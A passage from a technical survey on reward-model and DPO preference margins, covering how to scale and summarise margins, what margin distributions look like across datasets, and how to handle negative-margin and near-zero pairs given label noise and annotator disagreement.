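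In simulations with known rewards, this method matched ordinary training with 61–83% of the data. Response time was a poor signal on MultiPref, a dataset of real annotations with four per comparison from a pool of 227 crowdworkers, perhaps because the recorded time included filling in reasons and ratings. Stated strength ("clearly" or "slightly" better) raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points, but it requires paying for several judgements of every pair.

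One problem with stated strength is that people judge the same pair inconsistently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, and the "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers left them out of their model tests.

### Scoring both responses

Both responses should be scored with the same version of the scorer and the same prompt format. Wang and colleagues found that reward scores kept rising during training while the gap between chosen and rejected responses hardly changed, so subtracting scores from two checkpoints would give a meaningless margin. Prompt format can also change which response scores higher. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that adding an explicit instruction to complete the sentence reversed 9–32%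 of reward models' choices on one test of gender bias.

A reward model should also not score pairs it was trained on, because training pushes their margins towards the labels. The true share of HH pairs with a negative mean margin is therefore probably higher than the measured 25%. One remedy is to split the data into parts and score each part with a model trained on the others. Another is to train each ensemble member on a random half of the pairs, as *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) does. With ten members, about five have never seen a given pair, and the average of their margins is less biased towards its label.

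### Putting margins on a usable scale

Reward models have no common unit, so comparing raw margins from two of them is meaningless. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports an extreme case, in which the average absolute score gap between male and female versions of a sentence was 26.975 for one reward model and 0.002 for another. The paper attributes this to the models' scales. Changing the scale does not change the sign of a margin.

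The simplest way to put margins on a common scale is to divide them by their standard deviation. Subtracting the mean as well, as standardisation usually does, would move zero and change which pairs count as negative. Dividing each dataset's margins by their own standard deviation makes every dataset's spread equal to 1, so comparing the spread of two datasets requires using the same scorer for both and dividing by the same number.

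Several papers normalise scores instead of margins. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) maps each model's lowest score in the dataset to 0 and its highest to 1, so one extreme response can set the scale for all the others. *DARC* (2026) subtracts the average score for each prompt and divides by the standard deviation for that prompt. This works with many responses per prompt but fails with two, because any two different scores then give a normalised margin of +1.41 or −1.41.

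Four other tools repair narrower problems:

- **Quantiles** replace sizes with positions, such as "the lowest 10% of margins". They allow comparison between scorers with different scales, but they hide where zero lies, so report the negative share beside them.
- **Length-averaging**, as in SimPO, removes the penalty on long responses from log-probability margins. It does nothing about a reward model that favours long answers. A correlation between explicit margins and differences in length is a warning of that.
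- **Clipping** replaces values beyond chosen limits with the limits themselves. Deng and colleagues set a lower limit of −2 and an upper limit that depended on how few pairs lay above it. Clipping tames outliers but makes all the pairs beyond a limit look alike.
- **Calibration by bins** replaces each margin with the observed rate at which independent labels agree with pairs of that size. It is the only one of the four that gives margins a meaning in terms of people's choices, and it needs new labels.

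### Summarising ten pairs

Suppose a reward model gives ten invented pairs the margins −3.0, −0.8, −0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 1.5, 2.2, 3.0 and 6.0. A second model gives every response twice the score, so it ranks them the same way. A margin counts as "near zero" here if it is between −0.5 and 0.5.

| Statistic | First scorer | Scale doubled | Doubled, then divided by 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share negative | 30% | 30% | 30% |
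| Share near zero | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Median | 0.65 | 1.30 | 0.65 |
| Standard deviation | 2.30 | 4.60 | 2.30 |
| Middle half of margins | −0.3 to 2.2 | −0.6 to 4.4 | −0.3 to 2.2 |

Only the negative share stays the same when the scale changes. The share near zero falls by two thirds because the band stays at ±0.5, even though the pairs are no clearer than before. The ±1.0 band that Deng and colleagues used for both reward-model and implicit margins has the same problem. Defining the band as ±0.2 standard deviations puts the share near zero at 30% for both scorers in the example. Subtracting the mean margin of 1.0 would have raised the negative share from 30% to 60%.

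A single extreme margin can also change the standard deviation a lot. If the largest margin were 16 instead of 6, the standard deviation would rise from 2.30 to 4.93, while the median and the middle half would not change. Reporting a quantile range as well is safest.

### Checking against independent labels

The last step is to sort the pairs by margin, divide them into bins, and collect new labels for a sample from each bin. The new labels should come from people or models that had no part in building the dataset or the scorer. For each bin, the analyst then compares the share of new labels that match the original ones to the share that the margins predict.

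The GPT-4 check on HH was a test of this kind. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 9.16 implies 99.99% agreement, but the top group reached only 95.6%, which corresponds to a margin of 3.1. The lowest group's 16.4% corresponds to −1.6. GPT-4's own errors may explain some of the shortfall. Small bins also make it hard to distinguish a weak preference from none, because near an even split the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 50 labels, compared with 2 with 500.

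Without reference labels to calibrate against, a rescaled margin is not a probability. Deng and colleagues mention calibration with histograms or isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the margin rises. Because clear reference labels are rarely available, they instead clipped the margins and rescaled them linearly to between 0 and 1. With clipping limits of −2 and 6, for instance, a margin of zero would become 0.25 rather than 0.5. This does no harm if the values are used only to rank pairs, but it would mislead anyone who read them as probabilities that a label is right.

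Independent labels also contain errors. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade health answers against 454 criteria. Any two of them agreed on 84–91% of the criteria, and the paper warns that even their majority vote is not ground truth. The OpenAI researchers who worked with Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other about summaries on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and their agreement reached 95% when they discussed the cases first.

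No scorer can fix every cause of disagreement. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, re-annotated part of HH and examined the pairs on which their annotators disagreed. They traced 28% of the disagreements to subjective questions, 29% to annotators using different criteria and 37% to annotators using different thresholds for the same criterion. In other pairs, both responses were harmful or false, and the original annotators had no way to say so. All these cases may have margins near zero, but a check that offers "no preference" and "both are bad" as answers can separate them.

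## What margin distributions look like across datasets, scorers and models

Most published margin distributions have a peak near zero and a tail on each side. They differ in the width of the peak, the length of the tails and the share of pairs with negative margins. These differences can come from the pairs, the scorer or the way the dataset was built.

### One reward model, several datasets

Scoring every dataset with the same reward model rules out the scorer's scale as a cause of differences between them. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five open datasets with FsfairX, a reward model from the Llama 3 8B family. The datasets were UltraFeedback; TuluDPO and ORPO, which are general-purpose mixtures; HelpSteer, which takes its labels from averaged ratings; and Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains programming answers. In every dataset except Code-Preference-Pairs,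 the chosen response scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. A second reward model gave similar results.

The shapes of the distributions differ more than these percentages do. Margins in TuluDPO, ORPO and UltraFeedback spread widely and have a long positive tail, while those in HelpSteer cluster around zero. TuluDPO and UltraFeedback share many pairs, so some of their similarity is expected. The programming pairs include both large positive margins and a group of very small ones, where the two programs do the same thing and the chosen one only adds comments.

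Djuhera and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset with DPO. The model's average score over 14 benchmarks rose from 50.1 before training to 54.0 with TuluDPO, 52.1 with ORPO, 51.4 with UltraFeedback, 50.4 with HelpSteer and 50.2 with the programming pairs. The small gain from HelpSteer fits their view that its near-identical responses provide a weak signal. But the gain may also be small because HelpSteer is much smaller than TuluDPO and a judge model rated 35% of its prompts average or worse. The programming pairs raised the average least, despite their long positive tail, because they improved programming scores but lowered several others.

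Deng and colleagues plotted margins for TL;DR, HH and UltraFeedback, using the Skywork reward model and a 3-billion-parameter DPO model. All six distributions concentrate around zero, which they interpret as a sign of ambiguous preferences. The DPO model's implicit margins all started at zero, and it trained on only 2,000 pairs, so many may also be near zero because training had not moved them far.

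The two scorers also use different units. These implicit margins leave out β, so at β = 0.1 an implicit margin of 1 corresponds to a preference probability of only 52%, compared with 73% for an explicit margin of 1. Peaks of equal width on the two plots would therefore imply very different degrees of confidence.

### Rating gaps and how people build pairs

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, plotted the rating gaps in UltraFeedback and in a 7,000-pair mixture from the company Argilla. They report that about half the gaps in each dataset are below 1.0. For UltraFeedback, that half seems to include gaps of exactly 1.0, because they count 18,653 pairs (31%) under a threshold of 1 and 30,653 (50%) under a threshold of 1.5.

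Rating gaps are never negative, because the chosen response is the one with the higher rating. When Djuhera and colleagues rescored UltraFeedback pairs with a reward model and kept the original labels, 20–30% had negative margins.

The rating gap also depends on how the rejected response is selected. Suppose a judge gives four responses ratings of 4.5, 4.0, 3.5 and 2.0. The usual version of UltraFeedback pairs the top-rated response with one picked at random from the other three, so the gap is 0.5, 1.0 or 2.5, with an average of 1.33. Always rejecting the lowest-rated response would make the gap 2.5.

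Construction also affects the margins that a reward model learns. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses datasets in which the chosen response is the best of N samples, and finds that raising N increases every margin in the reward that training aims at. A simple case shows by how much. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry reward is

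r(x, y) = log[p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)],

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of drawing y as the chosen and as the rejected response. Let the rejected response be an ordinary sample, and let F(y) be the share of samples that rank below y. With no ties, the best of N samples is y with a probability proportional to F(y)^(N−1) times the ordinary one. The margin between two responses is then

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = (N − 1) log[F(y) / F(y′)].

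A response at the 90th percentile beats the median response by 0.59 when N is 2 and by 2.35 when N is 5, so the margin between the same two responses roughly quadruples.

### Log-probability margins before training

*ξ-DPO* reports the starting margins of four datasets for SimPO-style training. Each consists of responses that a policy wrote to UltraFeedback prompts and a reward model then ranked. If a_w and a_l are the policy's average log-probabilities per token for the chosen and rejected responses, the paper's ratio margin is

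(a_w − a_l) / |a_w + a_l|.

It always lies between −1 and 1. In the red-wine example, where the averages were −1.5 and −2.0, it is 0.5/3.5, or 0.14.

| Dataset | Reward model that ranked the responses | 5% | 25% | Median | 75% | 95% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral | Weaker | −0.22 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Llama3 | Weaker | −0.28 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
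| Llama3-v2 | Stronger | −0.26 | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Gemma2 | Stronger | −0.28 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

In all four datasets, the policy initially gives the rejected response the higher per-token likelihood in about half the pairs. A negative log-probability margin at this stage is therefore almost no evidence that the label is wrong.

These quantiles do not support the paper's claim that strong reward models can separate responses of similar quality and so produce "low-gap" datasets, while weaker ones produce "high-gap" datasets. The two Llama 3 datasets use the same policy and differ mainly in the reward model, yet their distributions are nearly identical, and the stronger reward model's is slightly wider. Mistral, supposedly a high-gap dataset, has the narrowest range between the 5% and 95% quantiles.

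This is less surprising because the reward model determines which sampled responses form a pair and which one is labeled "chosen", while the policy determines the likelihood of each response. A dataset could therefore have small differences in quality and large differences in likelihood. The paper nevertheless sets the target margin at 0.90 for Llama3 and 0.35 for Llama3-v2. Nearly all of that difference comes from using the 99.9% quantile for Llama3 and the 95% quantile for Llama3-v2.

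The ranking by spread also depends on the measure. Gemma2's margins are less spread out than Mistral's across the middle half of the distribution (a range of 0.13, compared with 0.15), but more spread out between the 5th and 95th percentiles (0.56, compared with 0.45).

Margin distributions can have extreme tails. Sun and colleagues plotted the SimPO margins of a Mistral model on UltraFeedback. The mean was 0.18, and 80% of margins lay between −0.37 and 0.84, which corresponds to preference probabilities between 41% and 70% if the target margin is ignored. But the full plot needed a scale from about −20 to 20. Very short responses may explain some of these extremes, because an average over one or two tokens can be very large or very small.

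### How closely scorers agree

Explicit and implicit margins are weakly correlated on datasets other than UltraFeedback too. Deng and colleagues found almost no correlation between them on any of the four datasets they plotted, but implicit margins from 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models correlated strongly with each other.

Part of this contrast comes from the scorers' training. The two DPO models are from the same Llama family and were trained on a small sample of the dataset's own labels, while the Skywork reward model was trained on other data. The strong correlation between the DPO models therefore shows that the measurement is repeatable, but it doesn't show that the margins are right. Both DPO models' scores also sum log-probability changes over every token, so differences in response length could push their margins in the same direction.

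Two reward models can also disagree. In another test, Deng and colleagues paired the highest- and lowest-scoring of several sampled responses. All these pairs had large margins under the reward model that selected them, but some were ambiguous under a second reward model with a similar score on RewardBench. Such disagreement is likely because selecting the extremes often picks responses that the first model scored too high or too low. The second model makes different errors, so the gap tends to shrink.

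### Whether a broader distribution marks a better reward model

Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, compared the margins of three reward models on HH. Pythia-410M ranked 58.9% of test pairs correctly, Llama-7B-chat 71.7% and Llama-13B-chat 72.0%. All three distributions had a positive mean and positive skewness, and the more accurate models had lower kurtosis. The researchers concluded that a good reward model should have a broad distribution of margins.

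Skewness and kurtosis do not measure breadth. If μ is the mean margin and s the standard deviation, they are

skewness = E[((m − μ)/s)³] and kurtosis = E[((m − μ)/s)⁴].

Positive skewness usually means a longer right tail, and high kurtosis means that extreme values account for much of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Dividing by s removes the scale, as the ten invented margins from the discussion of summary statistics show:

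| Margins | Share positive | Standard deviation | Skewness | Kurtosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 70% | 2.30 | 0.51 | 3.3 |
| All doubled | 70% | 4.60 | 0.51 | 3.3 |
| Largest raised from 6 to 16 | 70% | 4.93 | 2.15 | 6.6 |

Doubling the scores broadens the margin distribution without changing its kurtosis or the accuracy. Raising one margin also broadens the distribution but doubles its kurtosis, so lower kurtosis does not indicate a broader distribution.

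Bradley–Terry training still gives a reason to expect wider margins from more accurate models, because it partly constrains the scale of the scores by pushing predicted probabilities to match the labels. A model that is right 59% of the time can't be well calibrated if it makes confident predictions. If all its margins had the same absolute size, a calibrated model with 58.9% accuracy would have margins of 0.36, and one with 72.0% accuracy would have margins of 0.95. The width here results from the accuracy, so multiplying the weaker model's scores by three would widen its margins without improving its rankings.

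The comparison also covers only two levels of accuracy, because the two Llama models are almost tied. Pythia differs from both in size and training. When Pukdee and colleagues compared four training sets, the model with the smallest margins had the second-highest accuracy.

Qin and colleagues then changed the margins directly. GPT-4 graded how much better each chosen response was on a four-level scale, and the researchers subtracted the grade inside the reward-model loss. Accuracy on HH rose from 60.8% to 61.7%, but the grades also gave the model new information about the pairs, so the gain can't be credited to wider margins alone. A version without GPT-4 subtracts the batch's average margin, but only for pairs below that average. It raised Pythia-410M's accuracy on HH from 58.9% to 65.2%, and Llama-7B-chat's only from 71.7% to 72.0%. The benefit of requiring larger margins seems to depend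 heavily on how weak the model was initially.

### Reading the shape

A tall peak at zero means the scorer gives nearly equal scores to the two responses in most pairs. The responses may be close in value, as with two programs that differ only in their comments. But a weak scorer, a DPO model after little training, or any scorer with a small numerical scale also produces a tall peak.

Noise in the scorer's training labels has the same effect. Deng and colleagues prove that random label errors shrink a reward model's parameters towards zero. For example, if random errors flip 20% of the labels, a 90% preference looks like 74%, and the best-fitting margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05. Rescoring a sample with a more accurate model can show whether the peak comes from the pairs or the scorer.

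A long right tail is better evidence of clear preferences when the scorer had no part in building the pairs. If the scorer did help build them, the tail may reflect a rule that pairs the best response with the worst. The tail can also come from a feature that the scorer overvalues, such as length, or from a few broken responses. Reading the pairs with the largest margins quickly exposes broken responses.

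With a heavy left side, the question is how many negative margins chance alone would produce, since even a perfect scorer disagrees with some labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the ratio of negative to positive margins of size m is

σ(−m) / σ(m) = e^(−m).

For every 100 pairs with a margin near +1, there should be about 37 near −1, and for every 100 near +3, there should be 5 near −3. Djuhera and colleagues found that 20–30% of margins were negative. Chance could therefore explain most of these if they are small, but not if many are below −3.

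An excess of large negative margins suggests that labels are wrong, that the scorer misjudges this kind of data, or that annotators used different criteria. On HH, wrong labels are the more likely explanation, judging by GPT-4's verdicts on the pairs with the lowest ensemble margins. The test also depends on calibration. If a reward model's scores are twice as large as they should be, chance alone will put 22 pairs near −3 for every 100 near +3, and the labels will look worse than they are.

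## What to do with negative-margin pairs

A pair can have a negative margin because its label is wrong, the scorer is wrong, people disagree about the two responses, or the model has not yet learned the preference. Deleting the pair makes sense if the label is wrong, but if the model has not yet learned the preference, deletion removes an example it needs to learn from.

### Finding the cause

| Cause | Check | Sign |
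| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong label | New labels from several people | Nearly all go against the original label |
| Wrong scorer | The same new labels, and a second scorer with different pretraining | People confirm the original label |
| Real disagreement | The same new labels | People split, and mostly keep their choices when asked again |
| Preference not yet learned | An explicit margin for the same pair | Only the log-probability margin is negative |

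The simplest check is to see which scorer gave the negative margin. A negative log-probability margin before training is little evidence of a wrong label, as the four SimPO-style datasets showed. If a good reward model gives such a pair a clearly positive margin, the label is probably correct.

Training provides more evidence, because the margin should rise as the model learns from similar pairs. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tracked each pair's loss over several passes through the data. Most pairs had a low average loss. In one group the loss stayed high, as a wrong label would cause, and in another it fluctuated and the model's predictions were near random. Many pairs in the fluctuating group were also hard for people to judge. Early passes are more informative, because a large model can eventually memorise wrong labels.

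Each pair with a negative explicit margin needs more than one new label. If people were evenly split on a pair, a single new label would go against the original half the time, three would all do so one time in eight, and five about 3% of the time.

Language-model judges can help find wrong labels, but they are bad at revealing disagreement among annotators. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a judge on the crowdworker comparisons in MultiPref. It picked a winner in 73% of pairs where annotators agreed and in 76% of pairs where they strongly preferred opposite responses.

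*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some human annotations reflect no underlying preference, and that researchers lack tools for telling which ones.

### Retraining on each tenth of the data

Wang and colleagues measured how low-margin pairs affect a reward model. They sorted the HH training pairs by the mean margin of their ten reward models, divided them into ten groups of about 15,000 pairs each, and trained a reward model from scratch on each group.

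Models trained on the two tenths of the data with the lowest mean margins did worse than random guessing on the validation set. Those trained on the next two tenths were about 50% accurate, and those trained on the remaining six did much better. About 25% of the mean margins were negative, so the negative pairs extended into the third tenth, which was uninformative rather than harmful.

Random labelling errors would leave a model near 50% accuracy. Accuracy below that means the labels in the lowest fifth consistently contradict the pattern in the rest of the data. When the researchers flipped these labels and retrained the model, accuracy improved.

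This doesn't prove that the labels were mistakes. Suppose that 80% of annotators prefer detailed answers and 20% prefer brief ones. The ten reward models would learn to favour detail, so the pairs labelled by people who prefer brevity would rank lowest. A model trained on those pairs would learn to favour brevity and score below chance on a validation set dominated by the majority. Flipping the labels would raise its score, even though they recorded real preferences. GPT-4's low agreement with the lowest-ranked labels is better evidence of error, although GPT-4 may share the majority's preferences.

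The benefit of flipping labels on the full dataset also depended on which labels the test used. Reward models trained without flipping did better on the original validation labels, peaking at around 4,500 steps. Wang and colleagues attribute this advantage to overfitting the noise. Models trained with flipped or smoothed labels performed more consistently across the original labels, GPT-4's labels and the subset on which the two agreed.

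Reward models trained with flipped labels also made reinforcement learning more stable. With no penalty for moving away from the reference model, policies trained on the unflipped reward models drifted from it rapidly and erratically late in training, while policies trained on the flipped ones drifted at a steady rate. GPT-4 rated the policies from the flipped reward models clearly better on harmful prompts, with a smaller improvement on helpful ones.

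#### Why the strongest tenth was not the best

The tenth of pairs with the largest margins did not produce the best model. Its training loss quickly fell almost to zero while its validation loss rose. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model can separate these pairs by surface patterns. It could get many of them right just by recognising a refusal, as in the pair about a singer's home address. With margins that large, training does little to teach the model anything subtler. Softening the labels kept the loss away from zero and improved accuracy considerably. Keeping only the clearest pairs is therefore a poor way to deal with label noise.

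Zhang, Jing and colleagues got better results with a less drastic selection. They trained one reward model on half of the pairs, chosen for their low, stable losses, and another on the full dataset, then used each to train a policy. On helpfulness prompts, the policy from the selected half won 40.7% of its comparisons and lost 21.6%, while the policy from the full data won 32.0% and lost 25.0%.

### How often people disagree

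Dataset builders often combine several annotations into one label before release, which hides disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual annotations for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers excluded cases where every preference was slight.

The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the causes, allowing more than one per pair.

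| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of these are differences in taste or interpretation. Even the last row includes more than labelling mistakes, because two people can notice the same error and disagree about how much it matters.

Ordinary reward models' margins barely reflect this disagreement. On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict averaged ratings put the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed and 1.34 points apart when they strongly disagreed. Small absolute margins were also a poor way to detect strongly disputed pairs. On MultiPref, four ordinary reward models had an AUROC (the probability of ranking a random disputed pair above a random undisputed one) between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.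 A model that predicted both a mean and a variance for each response reached 0.615 and predicted preferences just as accurately. So a large negative margin doesn't mean that few people would agree with the label.

Forcing annotators to choose between two acceptable answers also makes one of them look like a failure. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three answers as acceptable or not, with three participants per prompt. For 79% of 107 prompts, at least two answers had majority support. In one example, a question about the year of Malaysia's independence has two defensible answers: 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed. In a preference pair, one of them would have to be the rejected answer. The study is small, and its prompts were deliberately chosen to cover topics on which people's backgrounds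 matter.

### What happens to minority views

In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tracked implicit margins while training GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B with DPO. They used GPT-3.5 to turn survey questions about global issues into dialogues whose responses expressed different opinions. The chosen opinions followed the survey results for a country, and the rejected ones were random. During training, margins rose on test pairs whose chosen response expressed the most common opinion, but stayed negative and kept falling on pairs that favoured the least common one.

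Some of this is what a correct fit looks like. If 75% of people prefer response A to B, the best margin is +1.10 for pairs labelled A and −1.10 for pairs labelled B. The policy's behaviour is much more lopsided than these margins suggest, because DPO divides them by β to get a change in log-probability. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that finds A and B equally likely, the odds of writing A rather than B become

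(0.75 / 0.25)^(1/0.1) = 3¹⁰ ≈ 59,000 to 1.

A quarter of the people prefer B, but the model would almost never write it. Yao and colleagues found that the gap between the model's answers and the survey respondents' widened during DPO training.

Dropping negative-margin pairs makes the data lopsided, as flipping them does. If 100 labels favour response A over response B by 75 to 25, dropping the minority's labels leaves 75 to 0, and flipping them gives 100 to 0. In both cases every remaining label favours A, so no finite margin minimises the loss.

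The choice of scorer affects whose pairs are removed. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models consistently match the opinions of some social groups better than others, with a similar ranking of groups across models. Combining the votes of several reward models to identify wrong labels would not remove a bias they share.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) keeps negative-margin pairs, which are usually filtered out. To train a reward model for a cultural minority, it uses only the minority's pairs that a general reward model gets wrong, on the grounds that the others teach nothing specific to the group.

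Yao and colleagues have the model state an opinion first and then write a response that expresses it. One part of the loss trains the model to state each opinion in proportion to its share in the group. The other applies DPO with the opinion as part of the input, so a label favouring response A under one opinion no longer contradicts a label favouring response B under another. The method brought the model's opinions closer to the survey's, but it requires data on what each group believes.

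### Pairs that the reference model misorders

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, study pairs in which the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability. About 45% of UltraFeedback pairs were like this even with a reference model already trained with SimPO.

DPO reduces a pair's weight once the policy improves on the reference, even if the policy still has the order wrong. In the paper's example, β is 1, the reference model's log-probability margin is −3 and the policy's is −1. The implicit margin is −1 − (−3) = 2, so the weight is only 0.12. The proposed repair, HyPO, replaces a negative reference margin with zero:

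m = β [Δ_policy − max(0, Δ_reference)],

where Δ is a log-probability margin. In the example m becomes −1, and the weight rises to 0.73. Pairs that the reference model orders correctly are unaffected.

In a comparison that changed only this term, the length-controlled win rate of a Llama 3 8B model rose from 24.3% to 28.8%. The share of held-out pairs where the policy gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one rose from 55.9% to 60.4%. The paper's headline result for the same model, 34.7%, also relies on a better reference model and a target margin.

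Response length complicates the diagnosis because these margins use whole-response probabilities. In the red-wine example, the reference margin was −65, mostly because of length. DPO would give that pair a weight of 0.18 at this point, and HyPO would give it 0.99. HyPO would therefore train the model strongly to make a 60-token answer more probable than a 20-token one, which has little to do with whether the model can explain how to treat a wine stain.

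Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that if the label is wrong and the reference model is right, HyPO can amplify the error. HyPO is best suited to pairs whose labels have passed an independent check.

### Dropping, flipping, smoothing and correcting

Label smoothing treats every label as correct with probability 1 − α instead of 1. The loss is then lowest at a margin of log[(1 − α)/α], or 1.39 when α is 0.2, so the margin no longer grows without limit.

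A noise-corrected loss instead builds the labelling errors into the predicted probability. If a fraction η of labels are flipped at random, the probability of seeing a given label is (1 − η)σ(m) + ησ(−m). Taking the negative logarithm and leaving out a constant gives the loss that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*:

L = −log[(e^m + a) / (e^m + 1)], with a = η / (1 − η).

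The table compares how strongly each treatment pushes a pair's margin towards its original label. Negative numbers mean a push away from that label. Smoothing uses α = 0.2 and the corrected loss uses η = 0.2.

| Treatment | m = −4 | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Drop if negative | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Flip if negative | −0.02 | −0.27 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
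| Smooth all labels | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| Noise-corrected loss | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

When the model strongly contradicts a label, smoothing still pushes it hard towards that label. The corrected loss nearly ignores such a pair but still trains the model on mildly negative ones. It therefore works like dropping pairs, except that it reduces each pair's influence by degrees and can restore it as the model improves. It will also nearly ignore a correct label if the model is confidently wrong.

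Wang, Liu and colleagues compared these losses on HH after randomly flipping some labels, on top of any existing errors. They used GPT-5 to judge each trained Llama 3.2 3B model against the same model before preference training.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Label smoothing | 85.3% | 80.2% | 70.9% |
| rDPO, an earlier noise correction | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% |
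| New noise-corrected loss | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |

Smoothing every label hardly helped, but Wang and colleagues found that smoothing the lowest tenth did help in the HH tenths experiment. The benefit therefore seems to depend on finding the suspect pairs first.

The earlier correction helped less with explicit reward models. With 40% of labels flipped, Zhang, Jing and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 62.8% for ordinary training, 61.9% for smoothing and 62.3% for the rDPO correction. Their own method, which reached 68.2%, trains two reward models together. In each batch, each model picks the 70–80% of pairs on which its loss is lowest, and the other model learns from them. A model that picks its own data tends to keep the pairs that agree with its mistakes. Accuracy on RewardBench was 67.6% when a single model filtered its own data, compared with 74.4% when two models filtered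 for each other.

Testing noise correction on random flips favours the method, because real disagreement is not random. The derivation by Wang, Liu and colleagues assumes that everyone would agree if nobody made errors. With η = 0.2, a real 70–30 split becomes a predicted 83–17 split, and an 80–20 split becomes unanimous. They prove that setting η too high does no harm under this assumption, but where people truly disagree, a higher η removes larger minorities from the predictions.

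Estimates of η therefore need care. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic tool that flagged 39% of HH examples and 6% of UltraFeedback examples as possibly mislabelled. But each example is a single response, and a chosen response in one HH pair can easily be worse than a rejected response in another, so 39% is not an error rate for pairs. Zhang, Jing and colleagues suggest re-annotating a random 5% of the data. Having several annotators label each pair in that sample would also show how much of the apparent noise is disagreement between annotators.

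## What to do with near-zero pairs

A margin near zero can come from a true tie, two nearly identical responses, a trade-off between qualities, or a preference that is too hard for the model to learn. Researchers have tried dropping such pairs, training on them with a different loss, and labelling them as ties.

### Telling the kinds apart

In a true tie, the responses are equally good, like two solutions that reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by different steps. Near-duplicates share almost all their content, like two programs that differ only in their comments. In a trade-off, each response is better in some way, but averaging the ratings can hide this. For example, a response rated 5, 5, 3 and 3 on UltraFeedback's four criteria has the same mean as one rated 3, 3, 5 and 5.

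A preference can also be obvious to people but too hard for the model to learn. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The chosen answer is right and the rejected one is wrong, but the pair was near the limit of what a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model could learn.

| Kind of pair | Answers from people who may say "no preference" | Ratings on separate qualities | Content of the responses |
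| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True tie | Mostly "no preference" | About equal | Different |
| Near-duplicate | Mostly "no preference" | About equal | Almost the same |
| Trade-off | Split between the two responses | Differ in opposite directions | Different |
| Too hard for the model | Mostly the same response | Favour one response | Either |

Pairs that are ties, near-duplicates or trade-offs tend to have near-zero explicit margins. A pair that is too hard for a model keeps a near-zero or negative implicit margin after the model has trained on similar pairs, but a larger model may give it a clearly positive one.

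### How similar responses can both become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected response's log-probability drops more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen responses' average log-probability during training. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be just as good or much worse.

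The mechanism is easiest to see with responses of one token. A language model turns the prompt into a vector h and gives each possible next token z a score w_z · h, where w_z is that token's own vector. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum gives the probabilities. If the chosen response is "No" and the rejected one is "Never", the sum cancels and the log-probability margin is (w_No − w_Never) · h. Training raises this margin by moving h in the direction w_No − w_Never. A step of size s changes the score of every token z by

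s × w_z · (w_No − w_Never).

In an invented model, "No" and "Never" differ only on a scale of negativity, where "No" is at 1, "Never" is at 2 and "Yes" is at −1. The difference w_No − w_Never is then −1. Each step of size 1 in that direction lowers the score of "No" by 1 and "Never" by 2, and raises the score of "Yes" by 1.

| | Start | After one step | After two steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
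| Probability of "No" | 85% | 67.7% | 23.7% |
| Probability of "Never" | 10% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
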